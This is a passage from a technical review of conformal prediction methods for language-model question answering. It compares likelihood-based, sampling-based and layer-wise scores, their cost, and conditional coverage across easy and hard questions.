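One of their confidence scores is the sum of the likelihoods in the set, and another is the highest of them. Suppose λ₂ is 0.05, λ₃ is 0.9, and the score is the sum. The model first samples "Jupiter", which has a likelihood of 0.50 and enters the set. The next two samples are left out, because one is "Jupiter" again and the other is "Mars", whose likelihood of 0.02 is below λ₂. The model then samples "Saturn", with a likelihood of 0.45. Adding it brings the sum to 0.95, which is above λ₃, so sampling stops after four samples with two answers in the set.

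With three thresholds, the software cannot simply sort the calibration scores and read off one value. Quach and colleagues instead use a method called Learn Then Test. It tries many combinations of thresholds and treats each as a hypothesis to reject, namely that this combination's true error rate is above the permitted rate ε. If a combination fails on k of n calibration questions, the p-value is the probability of k or fewer failures when the true rate is ε:

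p = P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ k).

A correction for multiple tests keeps the chance of accepting any invalid combination below δ, which Quach and colleagues set to 5%. Among the accepted combinations, the method picks one that gives small sets and takes few samples after the first correct answer.

CLM guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the thresholds it chooses have a true error rate of at most ε. This is stricter than the guarantee of split conformal prediction, which holds on average over calibration sets. With 100 calibration questions and ε = 10%, a single combination of thresholds may fail on at most four questions, since four failures give a p-value of 0.024 and five give 0.058. Split conformal prediction would allow nine. CLM therefore tends to cover more than the target when there are few calibration questions, which makes its sets larger.

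On TriviaQA with LLaMA-13B, Quach and colleagues found that the two likelihood-based confidence scores gave sets less than half the size of those from a baseline that keeps the first K samples, averaged over a range of error rates. Most of the reduction seems to come from removing unwanted responses rather than from access to logits. The baseline rejects nothing, so ten copies of one answer count as ten. A version that stops after a fixed number of samples but rejects duplicates produced sets about as small as the likelihood-based scores did. However, Quach and colleagues list that version among those with access to logits, so its rejection step may also use likelihood.

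The results on longer texts support this reading. For radiology reports and news summaries, which rarely repeat word for word, the plain baseline's sets were competitive in size. Likelihood helped more clearly in deciding when to stop sampling, where using the highest likelihood in the set as the confidence score mostly gave the fewest unnecessary samples.

### Entropy from 20 samples

Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, compared entropy computed from 20 one-token samples with entropy computed from logits. They used AUROC to measure how well each separated right from wrong answers. The table shows their results, averaged over six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

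| Dataset | Entropy from logits | Entropy from samples |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.661 | 0.673 |
| MedMCQA | 0.618 | 0.626 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| MedQA | 0.599 | 0.598 |

The differences are small and disappear on MedQA, but any advantage for samples is surprising because, with one-token answers at a temperature of 1, entropy from 20 samples is a noisy estimate of the entropy from logits.

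A likely reason is that Yang and Liu marked a question as correct if the most frequent sampled answer matched the reference. Suppose the model gives the right option a probability of 0.40 and a wrong one 0.35. In some batches of 20 samples, the wrong option comes out ahead by chance, and those batches tend to be closely divided. Sample entropy reflects how divided a particular batch is, which entropy from logits can't capture. Grading the model's most probable option instead would remove sample entropy's advantage.

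Yang and Liu's study does not compare answer sets with and without logits. Entropy cannot rank the options, and the study reports set sizes for only one score. Those sets shrink as models improve. Yang and Liu also round the rank of the threshold down instead of up, which breaks the coverage guarantee. With 20 calibration questions and a 90% target, rounding down gives 18/21, or 85.7% coverage.

### A score from the model's layers

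Hidden states give a user more than the final logits, since they show how the model's prediction develops from layer to layer. *Beyond Surface Statistics* applies the model's output layer to the hidden state of every layer, which gives each layer its own probabilities for the next token. For a sampled response, it then computes how much the question raises the response's average token log-probability at each layer:

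information at layer ℓ = average of [log pℓ(token | question, earlier tokens) − log pℓ(token | earlier tokens)].

If a layer gives the letter B a probability of 0.50 with the question and 0.125 without it, the information is ln(0.50/0.125), or about 1.39. The method sums this information over the layers, then rescales the totals for each question so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest almost 1. An answer's reliability is the average of its mean rescaled information and its share of the samples, and its nonconformity score is one minus its reliability.

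The paper compares this score with SConU-Pro, the screening method that abstains on questions with unusually high uncertainty. For MMLU-Pro, the paper uses one subject for calibration and another for testing.

| Test | SConU-Pro: coverage | SConU-Pro: set size | Layer-wise: coverage | Layer-wise: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro across subjects, average of five models | 85.6% | 2.17 | 88.1% | 1.80 |
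| MedMCQA, Qwen-2.5-7B | 76.8% | 1.70 | 77.4% | 1.63 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen-2.5-7B | 78.5% | 2.30 | 80.8% | 1.98 |
| CoQA, Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.7% | 2.42 | 77.4% | 2.09 |

In the first three rows, the layer-wise score produces smaller sets with higher coverage, so a more lenient threshold cannot explain the gain. The gain is largest when the calibration and test subjects differ. Within MedMCQA, the gain is only 0.07 answers, which gives little reason to prefer hidden states when the test questions resemble the calibration questions.

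The cause of the improvement is uncertain. Half of the new score is answer frequency, which requires no access to the model's internals. The paper's tables include no results for frequency alone, or for the final layer alone, which would show whether the earlier layers matter. The baseline also differs in its screening of questions. If SConU-Pro declined its most uncertain questions, its averages cover easier questions than the layer-wise averages do.

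The set sizes on MMLU-Pro also look too small for a test with about 9.5 options per question. Qwen-2.5-3B's layer-wise sets averaged 1.91 options at 87.2% coverage. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested a 4-bit version of the same model on MMLU-Pro, and its softmax sets averaged 6.96 options at 89.8% coverage. A better score cannot explain the gap, because the SConU-Pro baseline also averaged only 2.31 options. The two papers probably evaluated different selections of questions.

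The rescaling also causes a problem when all the samples agree. On multiple-choice questions, every response is one token, so unanimous samples all have the same information, which the published formula rescales to 0. The unanimous answer then has a reliability of 0.5 and a nonconformity score of 0.5. If one sample in ten disagrees and the majority answer has more information, the majority answer's score is about 0.05. Taken literally, the formula treats unanimous answers as less reliable than contested ones like this. The results may come from code that handles unanimous samples differently.

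### Newer models

*TECP* (Xu and Lu, 2025) does not settle the question either. It tested six somewhat newer models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with ten samples per question. The paper calls its score "logit-free", but the score sums the entropy of the model's whole next-token distribution at every position, which requires the full logits. The baseline, ConU, needs only text.

For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the sets contained an average of 9.02 responses at a permitted error (α) of 10%, 5.10 at 50% and 1.02 at 90%. For every model, dataset and error rate, the average size was within about 0.1 of 10 × (1 − α), the average expected from keeping each of the ten responses at random with probability 1 − α. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) also compares its multiple-choice sets with random ones. At 90% coverage, Qwen's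 sets from token probabilities contained 63% of the options in English, compared with 90% for random sets, so its score was clearly informative.

The pattern in Xu and Lu's results probably comes from their calibration, which allows the threshold to be set from the scores of all sampled responses instead of only the correct ones. About 1 − α of all responses then fall below the threshold, regardless of how good the score is. They report no set sizes for ConU and compare the two methods only by error rate.

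Work on current systems has largely moved to other questions. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) focuses on the black-box setting, arguing that all state-of-the-art models are now black boxes. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes recent methods that calibrate when a reasoning model should stop thinking or when to reject an agent's work. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) defines a likelihood score for users with access to log-probabilities and a version of the LofreeCP score for users without it.

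The direct comparisons of set size described here include no models released after 2024, and none of the models reasoned at length before answering. A researcher could fill this gap with an open reasoning model by drawing 20 chains per question, scoring the options both by counting answers and by averaging their probabilities, and calibrating both scores on the same questions. If the model puts nearly all its probability on one option at the end of each chain, the two scores should give almost the same sets.

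### Cost per question

For multiple-choice questions without reasoning, using logits takes much less compute than sampling. One pass over the prompt gives the probability of every option, while the sampling methods generate 10 to 50 answers. In free text, this difference mostly disappears because likelihood can only rank answers the model has already generated.

| Method | Access | Answers generated per question | Other work |
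|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score, multiple choice | Log-probabilities | One token | None |
| Frequency score in Conformal Cascade | Text | 16 from each model it uses | None |
| LofreeCP | Text | 20 or 30 | Comparing word vectors |
| Sequence likelihood, free text | Log-probabilities | One for each candidate drawn | None |
| CLM | Log-probabilities | Up to 20 | Measuring word overlap |
| Layer-wise score | Hidden states | 10, 20 or 50 | Scoring each response again without the question |
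| CAELUM | Text | 50 | Writing five clarifications, clustering |

Sampling 20 single-letter answers takes much less than 20 times the computation of sampling one if the software reads the prompt only once, because most of the computation goes into reading the prompt. When the model reasons before answering, most of the computation goes into generating text. If a chain takes 2,000 tokens, 20 chains take 40,000, whether the user counts the answers or averages their probabilities. Reading the probabilities after a single chain requires only 2,000 tokens, but doesn't show how much the chains disagree.

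To calibrate on 1,000 questions with 20 samples each, the user must generate 20,000 answers before building the first answer set, and must do so again after changing the model, the prompt or the temperature.

A cascade can recover some of the cost by using a small model for easy questions. Dou and colleagues give the expected cost for two models as

c₁ + c₂ × P(the small model's set does not contain exactly one answer),

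where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of a full batch of samples from the small and the large model. If c₁ = 1, c₂ = 2.7 and the small model settles 80% of questions, the average cost is 1.54, a saving of 43% compared with always sampling from the large model. The cascade saves money compared with using the large model alone only if the small model settles more than c₁/c₂ of the questions, or 37% here. In the 33 of 72 cases where the small model never produced a single-answer set, the cascade cost 3.7, more than the large model alone.

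The comparison changes if the large model returns log-probabilities and can answer without reasoning. One answer from it costs about 0.17 in the same units (2.7/16), roughly a ninth of the cascade's average cost.

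## Whether answer sets grow on harder questions

Two scores can meet the same overall coverage target but give very different results on hard questions. Suppose a collection of five-option questions is half easy and half hard. On the easy ones, the model gives its top option a probability of 0.99 and splits the other 0.01 evenly. On the hard ones, the probabilities are 0.55, 0.26, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.05. Assume that these match the true probabilities and that the target is 90% coverage. The table compares the softmax score with the randomised cumulative score (APS) and counts the misses in 1,000 questions.

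| Score | Coverage (easy, hard) | Average answers (easy, hard) | Average set size | Misses (easy, hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99%, 81% | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 5, 95 |
| APS, random u | 90%, 90% | 0.91, 3 | 1.95 | 50, 50 |

Both scores miss 100 correct answers, but 95 of the misses are on hard questions with softmax, compared with 50 with APS. APS sets are also 30% larger on average. APS misses more answers on easy questions partly because it returns an empty set on about 9% of them, where the model was nearly certain. A user who mainly wants coverage on hard questions might prefer one answer on every easy question and three on every hard one, which gives 94.5% coverage with an average of 2.0 answers.

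### Why no method can promise 90% on every question

Ideally, the answer set for every question would have a 90% chance of containing the correct answer. No method can guarantee this with useful sets without assumptions about the data. To see why, suppose there are 1,000 calibration questions and a new six-option question that has a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn each time. The correct answer to the new question is B in one world and D in another, and the two worlds are otherwise identical. The calibration set includes this question at most 0.1% of the time, and when it doesn't, both worlds produce the same data. The model's probabilities are also the same in both.

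If a method guarantees 90% coverage on this question in the second world, it must include D at least 90% of the time there. It must then also include D at least 89.9% of the time in the first world, where D is wrong. The same argument applies to every other option, so the set must contain about 5.4 of the six options on average, which is no better than with random scores.

Vovk (2012) proved the exact version in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, adapting a lemma by Lei and Wasserman. If no input ever repeats, the sets from a method with this guarantee must contain, on average, at least a share 1 − α of all possible answers. Vovk notes an exception for inputs that do repeat, because a user could calibrate on earlier copies of them. Text questions can repeat, but a calibration set rarely contains many copies of one question.

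A weaker demand is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all questions, however anyone draws the group. A user can meet it by aiming for 99% coverage overall. That target permits 10 misses in 1,000 questions, and even if all 10 fell in one group of 100, the group would still have 90% coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) proved in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that, for numerical predictions, essentially no method improves on this crude solution. In the example above, 99% coverage with the softmax score would require answer sets containing all five options on every hard question.

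Coverage for groups fixed in advance is still possible. If the user calibrates each subject separately, the questions within a subject are exchangeable, and the ordinary guarantee holds for that subject. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists other workable substitutes, including coverage for each label and coverage that stays correct on average after weighting inputs by a chosen function. The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) explains that, under mild regularity conditions, coverage on individual inputs can also approach the target as the data grows.

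### Coverage by set size, subject and difficulty

Researchers often look for uneven coverage in test results with size-stratified coverage, which groups questions by the size of their answer sets and reports the lowest coverage of any group. This measure needs no extra information about the questions, but it can rank scores in the wrong order. The table adds a third score to the example, the answer's rank, which puts two answers in every question's set.

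| Score | Average set size | Coverage on hard questions | Coverage of the worst size group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.5 | 81% | 81% |
| Rank | 2.0 | 81% | 90% |
| APS, random u | 1.95 | 90% | 0%, or 90% without empty sets |

The rank score looks much better than softmax on this test, even though it never adapts to difficulty. All its sets have the same size, so there is only one group, in which easy questions compensate for hard ones. APS has equal coverage on easy and hard questions but fails the test completely if we count its empty sets. Even if researchers leave empty sets out, as Su and colleagues did, the groups depend on the score, so the worst groups of two scores may contain different questions.

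Small groups add a second problem. If true coverage is 90% in each of five groups and each group has 20 test questions, the worst group will show coverage of 80% or less about half the time by chance.

Grouping by subject avoids the first problem, because the groups are the same for every score. A common summary is the coverage gap, the average distance from the target over G groups:

coverage gap = (1/G) Σ |coverage in group g − (1 − α)|.

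Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* that this measure needs many test questions in each group and depends heavily on how researchers define the groups. With 20 questions per group, the average gap would be about five percentage points even if true coverage were the same in every group. Subjects also mix easy and hard questions, so coverage can be equal across subjects but poor on the hard questions within each.

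Measuring difficulty directly requires a source other than the score under test, such as the share of people who answer the question correctly. Whether the model itself answered correctly is a poor substitute, because a one-answer set always misses when the top option is wrong, even on an easy question. A score with 90% coverage on both easy and hard questions would therefore appear to fail. Results from other models are more promising. Azizi checked which questions had a correct answer among each of three models' samples, and any two models agreed on about 80% of questions, against 50–53% expected by chance. This suggests that models have some difficult questions in common, though they may also share the same mistakes.

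Braun and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require groups. They train a classifier to predict, from features of the input, whether the set contains the correct answer. If coverage is 90% everywhere, no classifier can do better than always predicting 0.90. With squared error, the largest possible improvement over that constant is the average of (0.90 − p(x))², where p(x) is the true coverage on inputs like x. In the worked example, this maximum improvement is 0.09², or 0.0081, for softmax and 0 for randomised APS.

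The measured improvement is a lower bound on average, because a weak classifier may miss a real pattern. Cross-validation is essential because a classifier tested on its training questions would find patterns that are only noise. The test also counts excess coverage as a deviation, which matters for frequency scores with many ties. A variant of the test separates excess from shortfall.

### Cumulative scores

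Cumulative scores even out coverage in the worked example because the model's probabilities are correct. In practice, larger sets do not always make coverage more even. In *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage*, Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2026) tested the softmax and APS scores on DistilBERT, a small language model they had fine-tuned to sort records into 134 categories. Replacing softmax with APS increased the average set from 1.2 to 3.4 labels, but the share of categories with at least 90% measured coverage fell from 62% to 55%.

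Boman's benchmark of May 2026 is the broadest recent comparison of scores, but it cannot show whether any of them is adaptive because it measures only set size for image classifiers. In 10 of 12 model-dataset combinations, the best score was the distance between the model's output for an image and its average output for the candidate class. With a ResNet-50 classifier on CIFAR-100, this score produced sets averaging 2.78 labels, compared with 6.71 for APS.

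No score was best in every setting, and their ranking depended on the classifier's architecture. The winning score also has no direct equivalent for question answering. It needs classes that recur across inputs, so that the average output for a class such as "horse" is meaningful. In question answering, option B means something different in every question, and most free-text answers are correct for only a few questions.

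### Adding or dividing by a measure of uncertainty

A user can also adjust a score with a term that depends only on the question, but the direction of the adjustment matters. In the worked example, the normalised entropy of the probabilities is 0.04 on easy questions and 0.74 on hard ones. Adding half of this entropy to the softmax score, as LofreeCP does with its frequency score, raises the score of the hard question's second answer above those of all the wrong answers to the easy question. After recalibration, easy questions get all five options and hard ones still get two. The average set grows from 1.5 to 3.5 answers without improving coverage on hard questions.

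Dividing the score by a weight that is larger on uncertain questions relaxes their cut-off, but calibration can cancel the effect. Suppose we use APS with u = 0 on an easy question and a hard one. Each top answer scores 0, and the hard question's second answer scores 0.55. Without weights, the threshold is 0.55, and the sets contain one answer for the easy question and two for the hard one. If we divide the hard question's scores by 2, the threshold falls to 0.275 and the sets stay the same. Dividing by 100 also leaves them unchanged, so we could not choose the weight by comparing set sizes.

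Azizi's CAELUM divides its cumulative score by

w(x) = 1 + between + λ × within.

"Within" is the average entropy of the answers to each clarification of the question, and "between" is the extra entropy from pooling the answers to all five. If one clarification about South Africa's capital always produces "Pretoria" and another always produces "Cape Town", the within term is 0. Azizi treats the between term as a sign of ambiguity and the within term as a sign that the model lacks knowledge. The ambiguity interpretation has little support, because the between term separated questions labelled ambiguous from the rest only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.53–0.63).

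The software tries 4,011 values of λ from 0 to 100 on validation questions and keeps the one that gives the smallest sets. Over 18 combinations of model and dataset, the tuned method and a simpler baseline with λ = 0 both averaged about 2.21 answers per set. In every combination, the difference between them was smaller than the variation between random splits. APS with no weight averaged 2.16, although coverage may have differed.

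To test whether the data could identify λ, Azizi also counted the validation questions whose sets changed size anywhere across the 4,011 values. In three of the 18 combinations, no set changed size, so every value was equally good. In the other 15, between 5 and about 1,800 values tied for the smallest average set size. The selected value was also unstable. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, it averaged 14.6 over four splits with a standard deviation of 23.8, while the average set size stayed close to 1.82.

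The likely reason is that most sets already contained every sampled answer, so a weight could not add any more. Sets changed size most often with Ministral-3-8B on AmbigInst (56% of validation sets), where the correct answer was usually among the samples. Even there, choosing λ to give the smallest sets does not aim for equal coverage across easy and hard questions. In the worked example, the smallest sets give 81% coverage on hard questions.

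### Separate thresholds for groups

Calibrating each group separately gives a guarantee that reweighting alone cannot. It also helps with errors that the model's outputs do not reveal. If a model gives 0.99 to its answers in law but only 80% of them are right, scores based on its probabilities or their entropy will not enlarge the sets. A separate threshold for law will enlarge them, because the law questions used for calibration include such mistakes. Grouping requires only the question, so it works with or without logits. CAELUM's classifier, which predicts whether a question has a correct sample, defines a group of this kind.

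In the worked example, separate softmax thresholds give one answer for easy questions and three for hard ones, an average of 2.0. Separate thresholds work much less well when groups are small. At a 90% target, a group with fewer than nine calibration questions has an infinite threshold and gets every candidate. With ten, the group's true coverage has a 10.7% chance of being below 80%, according to Ding and colleagues. Among 50 such groups, about five would fall that low. If groups overlap, Barber and colleagues use the highest threshold among the sufficiently large groups that contain the input, which enlarges the sets further.

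Results from image classifiers show both the need for separate thresholds and their drawback. With a single threshold on ImageNet, Ding and colleagues found 89.8% coverage overall but 50.8% for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos. Boman made ten CIFAR-100 classes rare, then gave each of the dataset's classes its own threshold. Each rare class made up about 0.1% of the images but appeared in 7–28% of the sets, depending on the score.

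As a compromise, Ding and colleagues pool classes whose correct answers have similar score distributions and give each pool one threshold. They use the overall threshold for classes with too little data. The guarantee then applies to each pool, not to each class within it. A user with many small exam subjects could pool them in the same way, as long as they use one set of questions to form the pools and another to set the thresholds.

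### Learning from similar questions

Neighbourhood conformal prediction sets a threshold for each input rather than for each fixed group, giving more weight to calibration examples whose embeddings are closer to the input's. Lavi and colleagues' cluster-frequency method keeps one threshold but changes the model's probabilities. It clusters the embeddings and counts how often each label occurs in each cluster. For a new input, it mixes the label frequencies of the nearest clusters and blends the result with the model's probabilities.

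Suppose the model gives "horse" a probability of 0.95 and "donkey" 0.05, but 70% of similar calibration images show horses and 30% show donkeys. Averaging these frequencies with the model's probabilities gives 0.825 for "horse" and 0.175 for "donkey", which makes it more likely that both labels enter the set. The usual coverage guarantee holds if the label counts and the threshold come from separate data.

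The table gives average set sizes at a 90% coverage target. The figures in brackets are the share of classes whose measured coverage reached 90%. The first four rows come from image classifiers and the last two from the DistilBERT text classifier.

| Data and score | One threshold | Threshold per class | Neighbourhood | Cluster frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, softmax | 1.8 (50%) | 3.9 (49%) | 1.9 (49%) | 1.9 (51%) |
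| ImageNet, APS | 35.2 (66%) | 42.8 (66%) | 15.2 (67%) | 15.1 (67%) |
| CIFAR-100, softmax | 8.0 (52%) | 11.2 (57%) | 8.9 (57%) | 7.9 (59%) |
| CIFAR-100, APS | 11.1 (52%) | 14.6 (56%) | 12.0 (57%) | 8.3 (59%) |
| Text, softmax | 1.2 (62%) | 4.1 (62%) | 1.3 (62%) | 2.5 (65%) |
| Text, APS | 3.4 (55%) | 6.2 (61%) | 1.5 (61%) | 1.5 (63%) |

Per-class thresholds enlarged the sets in every row. The cluster-frequency method had the highest share of classes at the target in 15 of 16 comparisons, which also included RAPS, SAPS and a second ImageNet test set. The method more than halved the size of the APS sets on ImageNet and on the text data, but doubled the size of the softmax sets on the text data.

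The percentages are less alarming than they look, and the differences between them are harder to interpret than they seem. A class with true coverage of exactly 90% will often fall just short in a finite test. The second ImageNet test set has 10 images per class, so even if every class had true coverage of 90%, only about 74% of classes would reach the target. The cluster-frequency method's best result there was 71%. Methods can also score higher on this measure by exceeding 90% coverage overall, and the main results do not list overall coverage. Lavi and colleagues acknowledge that the cluster-frequency method can leave a few rare classes with worse coverage than its rivals do, and their proof of local coverage assumes that the blended probabilities are correct.

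None of these experiments involved a model generating answers. To apply the idea to question answering, a researcher could count how often the model's first, second and third choices were correct on similar calibration questions, since the same ranks occur across questions with different answers. The method would not need logits, because a separate sentence encoder could find the similar questions and the researcher could rank answers by how often they appear in repeated samples from the model.
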